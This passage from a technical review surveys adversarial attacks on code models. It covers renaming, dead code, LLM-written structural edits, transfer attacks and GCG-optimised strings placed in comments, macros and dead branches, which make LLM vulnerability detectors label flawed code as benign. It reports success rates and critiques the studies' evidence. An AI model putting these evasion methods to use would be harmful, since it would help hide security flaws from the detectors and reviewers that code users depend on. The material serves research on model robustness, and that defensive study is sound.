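Suppose each class has ten programs. A pattern that occurs in five programs of each class gives −(5 × 5 + 5 × 5) = −50. A pattern that occurs in one program of class 0 and nine of class 1 gives −(9 × 1 + 1 × 9) = −18, so it separates the classes better. A pattern that separates them perfectly gives 0. The classes here are the model's own predictions, so the attack needs no correct labels, and it can find patterns that correlate with those predictions but have nothing to do with the task.

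A pattern specifies only the shape of the code, such as a comparison between a string and something else. GraphCodeAttack leaves the unknown parts blank and has a separate pre-trained code model fill them in to suit the surrounding program. To decide where to insert the result, it deletes each statement in turn and measures how much the target model's confidence falls. It then uses a decision tree to predict which pattern will work best and inserts the code next to the most influential statement. It repeats this greedily until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

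Nguyen and colleagues compared GraphCodeAttack with ALERT and with CARROT, which combines renaming with handwritten dead code. GraphCodeAttack had the highest success rate in five of six combinations of task and model. For authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for ALERT and 59.8% for CARROT. The initial probing requires extra queries, but the attacker can reuse the patterns for many programs.

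### Borrowing from a program of another class

CODA (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) narrows the search by comparing the program with a reference program that has a different label. To get a model to label a sorting function as a filter, for example, the attacker first tries features that a reference filter has and the sorting function lacks, such as a `while` loop or a variable called `lines`.

According to Duan and colleagues, CODA takes both structural edits and new names from such references. They point out that the available edits depend on the references, which may not suit the program under attack, and that the method can't attack a model that writes summaries because it needs labelled classes.

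CODA had an average success rate of 93.32% in tests on vulnerability detection. Its success rate on clone detection was only 24.55%, but that was still higher than the 20.65% reached by the best attack that only renames identifiers.

### HogVul: switching between names and structure

The 2026 attacks combine renaming with structural changes, and each kind of change builds on the other's results. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks vulnerability detectors with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate solutions gradually moves towards the best ones found so far.

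Each candidate, or particle, is a complete plan for renaming the program's identifiers. HogVul uses 20 particles and up to 20 rounds. It keeps track of the best plan that each particle has found and the best plan in the whole swarm, judged by how much they lower the model's confidence in the correct label. Each particle has a velocity V, with one value per identifier, which HogVul updates as follows:

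new V = ω × old V + C₁ × (own best − current plan) + C₂ × (swarm's best − current plan).

The weight ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6 during the search, so earlier movements count for less and less. C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 while C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3. Particles therefore explore on their own at first and later gather around the swarm's best plan.

A particle can't move halfway from one name to another, so HogVul converts each velocity V into a probability of changing the name, 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). A velocity of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a velocity of 2 gives 88%. HogVul also makes occasional random changes.

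If renaming doesn't improve the best result for two rounds, HogVul switches to structural changes, starting from the best renamed program. It has six rewrites for loops and branches. It picks common structures more often and multiplies the weight of control flow by 1.8. In a function with two loops and four other structures, the extra weight raises the chance of picking a loop from 33% to 47%. To choose a location, HogVul hides parts of the program and estimates how much each affects the model. If the structural search also stalls, HogVul resumes renaming from the best restructured program.

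The table shows success rates averaged over detectors based on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5.

| Dataset | HogVul | DIP | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 92.9% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
| DiverseVul | 86.3% | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| BigVul | 83.4% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| D2A (unseen) | 92.3% | 63.6% | 58.7% |

ALERT's renaming worked better than DIP's dead code on Devign, but DIP did better on the other three datasets. An attacker may not know in advance which kind of change will work on a given detector, which is one reason to combine the two kinds.

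The D2A test used code from OpenSSL and NGINX, two projects that the other three datasets did not include. With the same settings, HogVul succeeded on 95.79% of programs against CodeT5, 91.11% against GraphCodeBERT and 89.94% against CodeBERT. *HogVul* attributes this to its adaptive search. DIP's average success rate was slightly higher on D2A than on the other datasets, and ALERT's was only slightly lower, although DIP's rate against GraphCodeBERT fell to 35.56%. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the older attacks became much less effective on unfamiliar code. The test shows that HogVul works on new projects, but not that it adapts to them better than the other attacks.

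An attack's success rate against a vulnerability detector includes both false alarms on sound code and missed flaws. Only missed flaws, or false negatives, help someone who wants to hide a flaw, so Yang and colleagues ran HogVul on vulnerable code alone. The share of flaws that the detectors missed rose in every test, most clearly in four of them, but the paper shows the increases in a chart and gives no figures in its text.

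It is also unclear how many of HogVul's programs behave exactly like the originals. The paper describes its rewrites as preserving behaviour, but its list of rewrites omits the conditions on `continue` and on `switch` cases that fall through.

### Strike: letting a language model propose the edits

Strike, an attack by Duan and colleagues, has a large language model write structural changes for the particular program under attack, instead of using fixed rules or references. The default is OpenChat-3.5, an open model that the attacker can run locally.

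Strike divides the program into small blocks and works through four stages:

1. It asks the language model to insert one to four harmless lines into a block, written to look like a programmer's temporary checks.
2. It asks for equivalent versions of loops and branches.
3. It asks for a new order for independent statements.
4. It renames identifiers greedily, without the language model.

Each stage starts from the best program from the previous one, and the attack ends as soon as the target gives a wrong answer. In the first three stages, the language model writes ten versions of each block. Strike discards those that don't parse and keeps the five most similar to the original. It tests altered programs in batches of up to three and builds on the best. After two batches without improvement, it tests smaller batches and eventually moves on.

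In its renaming stage, Strike collects names from the 32 programs least similar to the target program in a random sample of 256. For each identifier, it keeps the 30 names closest to the original. It does this to find names that look plausible on their own but come from very different code. Like MHM, this stage can accept a change that doesn't help, in case it helps when combined with a later one.

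Strike had the highest success rate for every task and model in the comparison. It averaged 35.50% for clone detection, 98.54% for vulnerability detection and 73.51% for summaries. In one clone-detection example, it succeeded after 152 queries by inserting a few lines, while the four other attacks failed after 674 to 2,783 queries.

In vulnerability detection, Strike made the detectors miss between 98.54% and 99.23% of the flaws they had originally found, which is the error that matters most to someone hiding a flaw. But these detectors were only 64% to 65% accurate on unaltered code, about as weak as those RNNS attacked. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent but still small language model, was no more accurate. Strike misled it 99.96% of the time, compared with 96.18% for CODA.

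Duan and colleagues also removed parts of Strike to see what each contributed. These success rates are averages over the three tasks.

| Version | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| Without new loops and branches | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| Without reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| Renaming only | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
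| Structural changes only | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Averaged over the three models, renaming alone succeeded 55% of the time, structural changes alone 32%, and the complete attack 69%. Structural changes therefore added about 14 percentage points to renaming. Removing any one of the three kinds of structural change from the complete attack lowered its success rate by six to eight points. These drops add up to more than 14 points, which suggests that the three kinds work better together than separately.

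A stronger language model didn't consistently raise the attack's success rate. When GPT-5-nano replaced OpenChat-3.5, the rate rose from 32.45% to 34.69% for clone detection with CodeGPT, but fell from 98.82% to 91.54% for vulnerability detection. The number of queries for vulnerability detection also fell, from 1,409 to 332.

### Is the gain worth the cost?

Structural changes help most where renaming alone succeeds less often. For clone detection, Strike succeeds 35.50% of the time, well above the 20.65% of ITGen, a 2025 attack that only renames identifiers. For vulnerability detection on Devign with CodeT5, HogVul's 97.28% is only about one point above the 96.25% reported in ITGen's own paper. The newest combination isn't always the best. In one comparison against CodeBERT on Devign, SLODA, a 2025 attack that changes whole statements, succeeded 91.52% of the time and HogVul 87.79%.

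These attacks also depend less on names. Strike's structural changes misled the models in about a third of cases without any renaming, and a defender could not remove them by replacing all names with placeholders. But renaming misled all three models more often than structural changes did, so an attacker limited to one method would usually do better with renaming.

An attack with a larger search space can need fewer queries. *HogVul* reports a test on Devign that gave each method 30,000 queries in total. HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88.18%, DIP attacked 135 and succeeded on 70.74%, and ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66.05%. HogVul therefore used about 69 queries per program, compared with about 395 for ALERT.

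Strike's query counts vary more by task. Against CodeBERT, it averaged 155 queries per program for summaries, 906 for clone detection and 1,505 for vulnerability detection. It needed the fewest queries of any method for summaries, but ITGen and CODA needed fewer for clone detection, and ALERT needed fewer for vulnerability detection. Strike also made between 3.7 and 5.4 requests to its language model per program. If the attacker runs that model privately, these requests use the attacker's computing time and the target's owner can't see them.

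Structural changes are clearly more likely to break the program than renaming is. Duan and colleagues checked each type of change Strike had made and marked it as unverified if they could not confirm it was safe.

| Change | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| New loops and branches | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

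Strike's success rates count only programs that passed all the relevant checks. Duan and colleagues were also able to run about 88% of the eligible Juliet programs. More than 98% of the altered versions behaved as before, with flawed programs failing in the same way and sound ones giving the same output. Excluding those that didn't lowered the success rates by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that the changes preserve behavior in Juliet's test cases, but larger programs may have more hidden dependencies.

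Structural edits can also be easier to see than renaming. Dead code adds lines that a reviewer may question, especially with DIP, whose insertions have nothing to do with the surrounding code. Strike's language model writes lines that fit their context better, but they still serve no purpose, so a tool that deletes unused code could remove them before the target model processes the file. Such a tool would not undo a rewritten loop or reordered statements.

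## When does an attack carry over to a model the attacker has never queried?

The searches described so far query the target model, often hundreds of times per program. A transfer attack runs the search on a surrogate model instead.

### How a transfer attack works

1. The attacker chooses a surrogate model that does the same job as the target, or a similar one. It can be an open-weight model or one they train on public code.
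2. They build an adversarial example on the surrogate. They control this model, so they can use its gradients or query it as often as they like.
3. They check that the altered program is still valid and behaves like the original.
4. They submit the program to the target once.

In the sorting example, the attacker would alter the function until their own classifier answered "filter", then send that version to the real service. If the service also gives a wrong label, the example has transferred. (A backdoor can also pass from one model to another, when a developer builds on a model that someone has tampered with.)

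A transfer attack saves many queries. RNNS averaged 734 per program, so attacking 1,000 programs would take about 734,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for a transfer attack. However, the attacker can't adjust an attempt that almost works. The targeted attack by Quiring and colleagues, for example, succeeded less often when it used a surrogate model than when it queried the target.

### What the transfer rate counts

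The transfer rate is the share of examples built on the surrogate that also mislead the target, but studies differ on which examples they include. Suppose both models classify 100 programs correctly, and the attack fools the surrogate on 40 of them. The attacker then submits all 100 altered programs to the target, which misclassifies 16 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60. The transfer rate is 40% if a study includes only the examples that fooled the surrogate, and 22% if it includes all 100.

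- Counting all examples, the rate is 22 out of 100, or 22%.
- Counting only those that fooled the surrogate, it is 16 out of 40, or 40%.

An attacker can use the first figure to estimate how many of their programs will succeed against the target model if they submit them all, and the second to judge how far to trust a success on the surrogate.

*Usability as a Weapon* (2026) attacks code-writing models through the requirements in a coding request, and it uses the second kind of rate. It covers 33 tasks that all four tested models originally solved securely. A task counts as transferred if any request that worked on the source model also works on the target, so the attacker may get several tries. The three main studies below count all examples, including those that failed on the surrogate.

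Neither rate means much unless it is compared with the success rate of random changes. If random edits of the same kind and size would have misled the target on 20 of the 100 programs, then 22 successes are hardly evidence that anything carried over from the surrogate.

### From a small network to large language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether attacks transfer to large language models in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. Their surrogate was a seq2seq network with 48 million parameters that predicts a Python function's name from its body. The network was right only about 25% of the time, so they drew their 1,000 test functions from those it had named correctly.

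They altered each function with a white-box attack that another team had published in 2021. It decides where to change the program and what to put there by solving a single optimisation problem. Let P be the program's tokens, let zᵢ be 1 if the attack changes place i and 0 if it does not, and let uᵢ be the new token for that place. The attack looks for the z and u that minimise

loss((1 − z) · P + z · u), with no more than five of the zᵢ equal to 1.

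The permitted changes include renaming variables, replacing true and false constants, and inserting dead code or print statements. A low loss means the attack is working. Because each choice is all or nothing, the loss changes in jumps that do little to guide the search, so the attack averages the loss over small random shifts.

The altered functions fooled the seq2seq network 44.76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same functions to five large language models, which had to pick the right name from a list of 500. They also tried two defences that change only the prompt. One adds altered functions with their correct names to the solved examples. The other tells the model to remove print statements and unreachable branches before it answers.

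| Target model | Correct on original code | Attack success, no defence | With altered examples in the prompt | With the instruction to undo changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.49% | 30.15% | 24.71% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.04% | 14.63% | 16.57% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4% | 25.11% | 9.70% | 19.20% |
| Claude-2 | 59.6% | 22.99% | 10.91% | 20.97% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.0% | 53.33% | 66.67% | 74.44% |

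CodeLlama's figures rest on only 90 functions, because it tended to write long explanations instead of choosing a name.

The instruction worked much better when GPT-4 wrote it. Given pairs of original and altered functions, GPT-4 produced an instruction that cut the attack's success rate to 10.48% for GPT-3.5 and 4.30% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 also received a description of the possible changes, its instruction cut the rates to 6.07% and 3.86%. The paper claims that the first of these instructions completely removed the effect of the attack, but its own results contradict this. Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" was less useful. GPT-3.5 then declined to name 83.20% of the altered functions but also 27.8% of the original ones, while GPT-4 never declined.

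The tests of these defences were easy because the defenders knew what kinds of change to expect and the attacker did not adapt to the new prompts.

The attack results also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues did not try random edits for comparison, and their defence tests suggest that the models' answers were already unstable. Adding altered examples to the prompt made GPT-4 lose 8% of its correct answers on the original functions and Claude-2 lose 13%. Some of the 21% and 23% in the table may therefore come from answers that would have changed after almost any edit. The models also received each function as a string of tokens without indentation, which suited the seq2seq network but is not valid Python. Adding a print statement usually changes a program's output, so some of the altered functions fall outside the strict definition of an adversarial example.

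Later studies confirm that adversarial examples can transfer to newer models, but they disagree about whether larger models resist better. *Acoda* (2026) tested its altered programs on several large language models, including upgraded versions of the ones it had originally attacked. Smaller models were generally easier to mislead, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-Coder. Success rates reached 70%, but they include cases where the model refused to analyse the code. By contrast, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that programs rewritten by GPT-4 fooled Code Llama 56.57% of the time and the much smaller CodeBERT only 17.83%. That test used no surrogate, so it measures how sensitive the targets were, not how well an attack transfers. *Vulnerable Code Search* found that names chosen using a small model also misled the more recent GPT-5.4-mini and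 Gemini-3.1-Pro.

### Choosing changes as a bandit problem

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, treat the choice of changes as a contextual bandit problem, which involves dividing a limited number of tries between testing options with unknown payoffs and repeating the best one so far. In their attack, HABITAT, the options are types of insertion and the context is the place in the program. HABITAT keeps a separate record for each place because a comment might work well at the top of a function, while a dead branch might work well further down.

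It first finds places where an insertion is safe. It hides each place in turn, measures how far the program's vector moves, and keeps the three places with the largest effect. At each one, it chooses among a branch that never runs, a loop that never runs, an unused variable, an unused function, a comment and an empty print statement. It picks the insertion a with the highest value of

Q(a) + α√(2 ln t / N(a)),

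where Q(a) is the average reward of that insertion so far, N(a) is how often HABITAT has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and α controls how much to explore. Suppose that α = 1 and t = 20. A dead branch with an average reward of 0.6 after ten tries scores 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37. A comment with an average of 0.2 after two tries scores 0.2 + 1.73 = 1.93, so HABITAT tries the comment next even though it has done worse so far.

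The reward is the distance that the program's vector moves, plus one point if the attack succeeds. The extra point is hard to reconcile with the claim that HABITAT needs no feedback from the target, because only a classifier's output can show whether an attack has succeeded. Its effect depends on the scale of the distances. With CodeBERT, the altered programs had moved by about 221 on authorship attribution but only about 2 on vulnerability detection. Unless Li and Tang rescaled these values, success hardly affected the reward in the first task but affected it substantially in the second.

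The experiments compared HABITAT's basic search with random insertions and with CodeTAE, an earlier transfer attack, on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The success rates are averages over the three models.

| Task | HABITAT's basic search | Random insertions | CodeTAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 25.92% | 16.88% | 10.83% |
| Vulnerability detection | 23.57% | 11.54% | 10.58% |

The search beat random insertions on both tasks. On vulnerability detection, the older attack, CodeTAE, had results that differed little from those of random insertions, so it may have transferred nothing useful. The vulnerability detectors were also poor, with accuracies of 44% to 59% on unaltered code.

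HABITAT can also store what worked against one model and use it to guide an attack on another. A second bandit chooses which earlier model's record to follow at each place in the program. On vulnerability detection, drawing on two other models barely changed the average success rate (+0.05 points for CodeBERT, +0.50 for CodeT5 and −0.63 for UniXcoder). The records were more useful for authorship attribution, where the best settings reached roughly 32% to 36%.

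Li and Tang then tested the altered programs on three large language models that had played no part in the search, so this stage used no feedback from the targets. Each range covers the rates for the different models used to create the altered programs.

| Target model | Authorship programs | Vulnerability programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 16.84% to 41.58% | 55.61% to 64.56% |
| StarCoder | 6.72% to 9.90% | 3.16% to 9.09% |
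| StarCoder2-3B | 6.93% to 15.79% | 15.82% to 25.67% |

However, Li and Tang showed each target model the original and altered programs together and asked whether the two did the same thing, ignoring comments and code that never runs, rather than asking it to identify authors or look for flaws. They counted an answer of "no" as a success. The attack would therefore score 100% against a model that always answered "no", and they did not test unaltered or randomly altered pairs to measure how often CodeLlama answers "no" in general. "No" may sometimes be correct, since an empty print statement in Python outputs a blank line. The 64.56% that the paper highlights is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

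### Optimising on the surrogate or on the target

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They optimised a string of characters to make a detector classify flawed C and C++ code as benign, once on a surrogate, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and again directly on some of the targets.

The optimiser, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a placeholder string. At each of up to 500 steps, it uses gradients to propose 256 versions with a changed token and keeps the most promising. It maximises the average of

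log p(benign) − log p(vulnerable)

over ten flawed functions. If a detector gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.8 and "benign" 0.2, this value is −1.39. A string that reverses the two probabilities raises it to +1.39. Because one string has to work on all ten functions, the attacker can then reuse it on others without further optimisation.

Sun and colleagues put such strings in five places: the new name of an identifier, a comment, a dead branch, and, in C preprocessor code, the name of an unused macro or an `#ifdef` block that the compiler skips. They tested the strings on 5,000 flawed functions and counted only those that the detector had originally flagged. In each cell below, the first figure is for the string from the surrogate and the second is for the string optimised on the target.

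| Place | Llama3.1-8B | CodeAstra | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 34.66% / 43.49% | 4.72% / 85.41% | 1.31% / 16.27% |
| Comment | 64.50% / 42.01% | 78.60% / 63.06% | 4.00% / 69.59% |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.03% / 99.03% | 42.59% / 16.62% | 0.18% / 5.45% |
| Macro name | 96.33% / 65.46% | 75.48% / 98.87% | 86.83% / 85.25% |
| Dead branch | 59.79% / 86.66% | 72.12% / 97.51% | 1.58% / 32.86% |

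Optimising on the target gave the better result in nine of the fifteen cases, the surrogate's string did better in five, and one was a tie. An attacker who can see the target's gradients has more information, but GCG makes one small improvement at a time and can get stuck. When Sun and colleagues tracked it on the surrogate, the loss for identifiers fell steadily from 2.89 to about 1.3, while the loss for comments rose to 7.12, dropped to about 4.6 and then did not improve for 400 steps. A string from a failed search on the target may well be worse than one found using the surrogate.

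Sun and colleagues also suggest that strings from the surrogate benefited from training on several models, but those strings came from a single surrogate, so that can't be the reason. Chance may also explain the gaps. When they repeated the identifier attack on Llama with different sets of ten functions, the success rate had a standard deviation of 11 points, which is more than the gap between Llama's two identifier figures. They did not repeat the comment or macro attacks, so it is hard to say how much of those gaps is due to chance.

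For three further targets, they tested all five places using only strings from the surrogate. At least one of the five places worked for 99.38% of flagged functions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 87.00% on GPT-4o and 44.04% on GPT-5-mini. An attacker might have to submit five versions of a program to achieve these rates. The identifier attack also relies partly on the target's output, because it renames the variable, if any, that the target named when it first flagged the code.

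Evading some of these detectors shows little, because they were inaccurate even before the attack. CodeAstra flagged 69% of flawed functions and 70% of sound ones, which is no better than chance. GPT-5-mini flagged 74% of flawed functions and 54% of sound ones.

The size of the surrogate made a difference when the target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the attack renamed an identifier.

| Where the string was optimised | Success rate |
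|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.42% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 26.94% |
| The target itself | 92.60% |

Tripling the size of the smallest surrogate didn't help, but the 14B model did about four times as well as either small one. It still did less than a third as well as an attack using the target's own gradients, which took about 20 hours on one H100. A larger surrogate doesn't guarantee success against other targets. Replacing the 14B surrogate with the 32B model raised the rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.62% to 13.4%. In code search, the smaller of two surrogates had the larger effect on the models the attacker had not used.

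### Why would an example transfer at all?

One explanation is that code models rely on the same surface features, especially names. An ablation in *Vulnerable Code Search* supports this. The attack chooses new names using both the surrogate's gradients and the names' similarity to words in the search question. On the surrogate, removing either signal lowered the attack's similarity score by about eight points. On a larger model the attacker had not used, removing the gradients lowered it by only about four points, while removing word similarity lowered it by nearly 17. Names with a suitable ordinary meaning therefore carried over better than names chosen to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. This may not hold for vulnerability detectors, which, unlike search models, are not meant to match words in a question with words in code.

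Names seem to explain only part of why attacks transfer between detectors. Sun and colleagues attacked six models with strings from a surrogate, and against four of them, names were the least effective of the five places to put the strings. Random new names fooled their models 7% to 30% of the time, which overlaps heavily with the 1.31% to 34.66% for names from the surrogate. Comments gave much stronger evidence of transfer, since the optimised string succeeded 91.5% of the time and random tokens of the same length succeeded 13.2% of the time. The detectors' common weakness may therefore be that they rely on any text that has no effect when the program runs.

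The wording around the strings complicates this comparison. In the four places other than identifiers, Sun and colleagues surrounded the string with fixed text containing words such as "safe", "benign" or "verified". These words might influence any model that processes English, regardless of what the surrogate contributed. The random-token test suggests that such words alone were not enough in comments, but there was no similar test for macros, `#ifdef` blocks or dead branches.

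A second explanation is shared training data, which may contribute but doesn't seem to be sufficient. Models that learn from the same code could pick up the same accidental correlations, such as a link between the name `lines` and text filters. But Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence of transfer between GGNN and GNN-FiLM, two graph-based networks trained on the same dataset. (Li and Tang cite this work as having found perturbations that transfer between models, the opposite of what it reports.) Models from one family presumably also share much of their training data, yet strings from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B worked better on Llama3.1-8B than on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in three of the five places.

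Li and Tang favour a third explanation, that examples transfer between models with similar internal representations. They measured the distance between the vectors that different models produce for the same program. CodeT5 and CodeLlama were 3.6 apart, while CodeBERT was about 22 from both. For authorship programs, examples built on CodeT5 fooled CodeLlama 41.58% of the time, compared with 16.84% for those built on CodeBERT. For vulnerability programs, however, CodeBERT's examples did slightly better, at 57.74% compared with 55.61%.

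The measurement is also doubtful. The fifth number in a CodeBERT vector has no particular connection with the fifth number in a CodeT5 vector, so subtracting one from the other is a poor test of whether the models represent code alike. The result may mostly reflect how large each model's numbers are. Checking whether two models place the same programs close together would be more informative.

Li and Tang also found that the positions in the code that mattered most to one model were almost unrelated to those that mattered to another, with correlations below 0.1 for most pairs of models. However, adding dead branches and loops that never run worked against all three smaller models, so the type of change may transfer better than its position.

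It may also be that nothing specific transfers and the target is just fragile enough to change its answer after many kinds of edit. This could explain much of renaming's success against the detectors, but not the comment results. Chen and colleagues also report that examples from ACCENT, another renaming attack, transferred better than those from random or Metropolis-Hastings renaming. The choice of names would matter less if fragility were the whole explanation.

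### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Existing studies mostly compare already trained models that differ in size, architecture and training data at once. To learn how each of these affects whether an attack carries over, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect.

Researchers could test whether shared training data causes transfer by training four surrogates for one target. Two would have the target's architecture and two would have a different one. In each pair, one surrogate would train on the target's training programs and the other on an equally large set with no overlap. If shared data causes transfer, attacks built on the surrogate trained on the target's programs should transfer more often in both pairs. If architecture matters more, attacks built on the two surrogates with the target's architecture should transfer more often than attacks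 built on the other two.

To test reliance on names, researchers could train the target twice on the same programs, once with the original names and once with the names shuffled between programs so that they carry no information about the code. Renaming should then fail against the second version. If comments and dead branches from the same surrogate still worked against it, the surrogate and target would have to share some weakness other than reliance on names.

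To test whether similar representations help attacks transfer, researchers could train models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. Before running any attacks, they would measure how similarly each pair of models represents unaltered programs and predict which pairs should show the most transfer. Neither data nor architecture could explain any differences in transfer between pairs.

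Each experiment would need a baseline of random edits that match the attack's edits in kind, length and position, with the same fixed wording around them. It would also need several optimisation runs per model, since results can differ by ten points or more between runs.

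## What makes a changed program hard to notice?

A renamed variable is in plain view, although Chen and colleagues define adversarial examples for code as "typically imperceptible to humans". The attacker relies on nobody finding the new name odd, and whether anyone does depends on who is looking and what they are looking at.

### Three observers

A person reading the code judges whether its names and statements make sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues, who developed ALERT, argue that such a reader may reject unnatural code. They cite a finding that reviewers at Eclipse and Mozilla rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions.

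An automated check may be a compiler, a style checker, a security scanner or another model. It works on the exact characters in the file and is not affected by fatigue, but most such tools find only the kinds of problem they were built to find.

A service's operator can see every query from an account, in order. Even if the operator never looks closely at any one program, they can notice that the account has sent hundreds of similar ones.

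Yang, Fan and colleagues already separate two of these observers when they require backdoor triggers to pass inspection by both humans and machines. Attacks that search by querying the target model add the operator. A change can be hidden from one observer and obvious to another:

| Change | Person | Automated check | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible new name, found after 700 queries | Reads like ordinary code | Compiles without a warning | 700 near-copies of one program |
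| A Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, submitted once | Looks identical | A scan of character codes finds it | One query |
| An unrelated dead statement, built on a surrogate model | Looks out of place | A search for unused code finds it | One query |

*NameTrap* reports a case of the first kind. Three AI-based analysers and four conventional ones found none of the targeted weaknesses in files that the attack had changed only by renaming. But the files contained no vulnerable statements, so a check on the names might have done better.

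Readers are also more likely to notice a changed program if they can compare it with the original. Reviewers of a change to existing code usually see a list of altered lines, so renaming a variable in 20 places can mark 20 lines, however good the new name is. Reviewers of a new file have no earlier version to compare it with.

### What the usual measures count

Most papers measure stealth with a formula because asking people is slow, but the share of tokens changed can be a poor guide to what readers notice. Suppose a C function has 200 tokens. One attacker renames `count` to `total` in all 20 places where it occurs, which changes 10% of the tokens but may look ordinary. Another keeps the names and adds an eight-token dead statement, `int walrus = -7 * 3;`. This adds only 4%, but most readers would notice it.

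The share of tokens changed therefore ranks the two in the wrong order, because it counts every token equally regardless of meaning. The share of identifiers changed does worse, since adding the dead statement renames nothing and so scores zero.

A single rate for all programs can also hide large changes to short ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues divide the total number of renamed variables in all programs by the total number of variables. If an attack renames one of two variables in a short program and one of 18 in a long one, their formula gives 2/20, or 10%, even though a reader of the short program would see half its variables change. Averaging the two programs' own rates gives 28%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also measure how much the length of each name changes, which penalises replacing a short name with a very long one but not with a strange name of the same length.

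Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Changing `count` to `court` takes one replacement, while changing it to `total` takes four. By this measure `court` is the stealthier name, although it makes no sense in a function that counts things.

CodeBLEU combines four scores: the overlap in short runs of tokens, the same overlap with extra weight for keywords, the match between syntax trees, and the match between the paths that data takes through the program. The last two ignore variable names. With the usual equal weights, a consistent renaming therefore scores at least 0.5 out of 1, and replacing `count` with `walrus` scores the same as replacing it with `total`. CodeBLEU is better suited to measuring how much a program's structure has changed, but it doesn't measure whether the new structure looks odd.

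Embedding similarity compares the vectors that a model produces for two names or two programs, usually with cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction. Unlike edit distance, it can detect that `count` and `total` are related. But names that occur in similar places, such as `min` and `max`, also tend to have similar vectors, and swapping those would confuse readers. In a long program, a single odd statement may hardly change the vector. The encoder may also share the target model's weaknesses, which would make its similarity scores a poor measure of what a person would notice.

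Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under a language model. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose every token in the original function has a probability of 0.5, which gives a perplexity of 2. The new name has a probability of 0.01 where it first appears and 0.5 after that, because the model has now met it. In the dead statement, four tokens have a probability of 0.01 and the other four 0.5.

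| Measure | Renaming `count` | Adding the dead statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed or added | 10% | 4% |
| Identifiers renamed | 10% | 0% |
| Edit distance in tokens | 20 | 8 |
| Perplexity (2.00 before) | 2.04 | 2.16 |

In this example, only perplexity ranks the dead statement as the more conspicuous change, but the rise is small because the formula averages over the whole function. The statement alone has a perplexity of about 14, so a check that scores each line separately would be much more likely to find it. Such a check would also flag unmodified code with unusual constants or rare library calls. It would also be less suited to catching an attack like ALERT, which takes its candidate names from a language model and so favors names that the check would score as likely.

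### What programmers said about altered code

Human ratings avoid many of these problems, but the ratings depend on what raters are asked. For the ALERT paper, Yang, Shi and colleagues sampled 100 C snippets of at most 200 tokens. Three attacks had succeeded on all of them: ALERT, the original MHM, and a version of MHM restricted to ALERT's candidate names. Each snippet also had at least one variable that all three attacks had renamed.

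Four programmers with computer science degrees and at least four years' experience compared every original with its three altered versions. The researchers highlighted the changed names but did not reveal which attack had produced them. The programmers rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

ALERT's names averaged 3.95. The original MHM's names averaged 2.18 according to the paper's introduction and 1.86 according to its results, both well below the midpoint of the scale. The restricted version of MHM scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so the choice of candidate names mattered far more than the search method.

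These ratings show that programmers find ALERT's names acceptable when someone points them out, but not whether they would notice the names unprompted. Highlighting draws attention to a name that a reader might have skimmed over, but seeing the original beside it also makes the new name easier to understand. The statement they rated covers both naturalness and meaning, although a name can look natural and still mean something else. Four people are also too few to represent programmers in general.

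Later studies have used similar questions. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), which introduced CODA, used the same design with 450 pairs of snippets. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, while CARROT, which renames identifiers and also inserts handwritten dead code, averaged 2.94. ALERT scored half a point higher in this study than in its own, so scores from different studies are not comparable even when the design is the same.

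*NatGVD* (2025), which attacks vulnerability detectors that read code as a graph, asked ten people about structural changes to code. Six had more than ten years' experience in software development. All ten said the changes looked natural. Four would not split a condition or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop in the way shown, but they had seen others do it. The paper concludes that experienced programmers would overlook such code in a real project. However, the participants judged a list of transformations with examples and did not have to find an altered program among ordinary ones.

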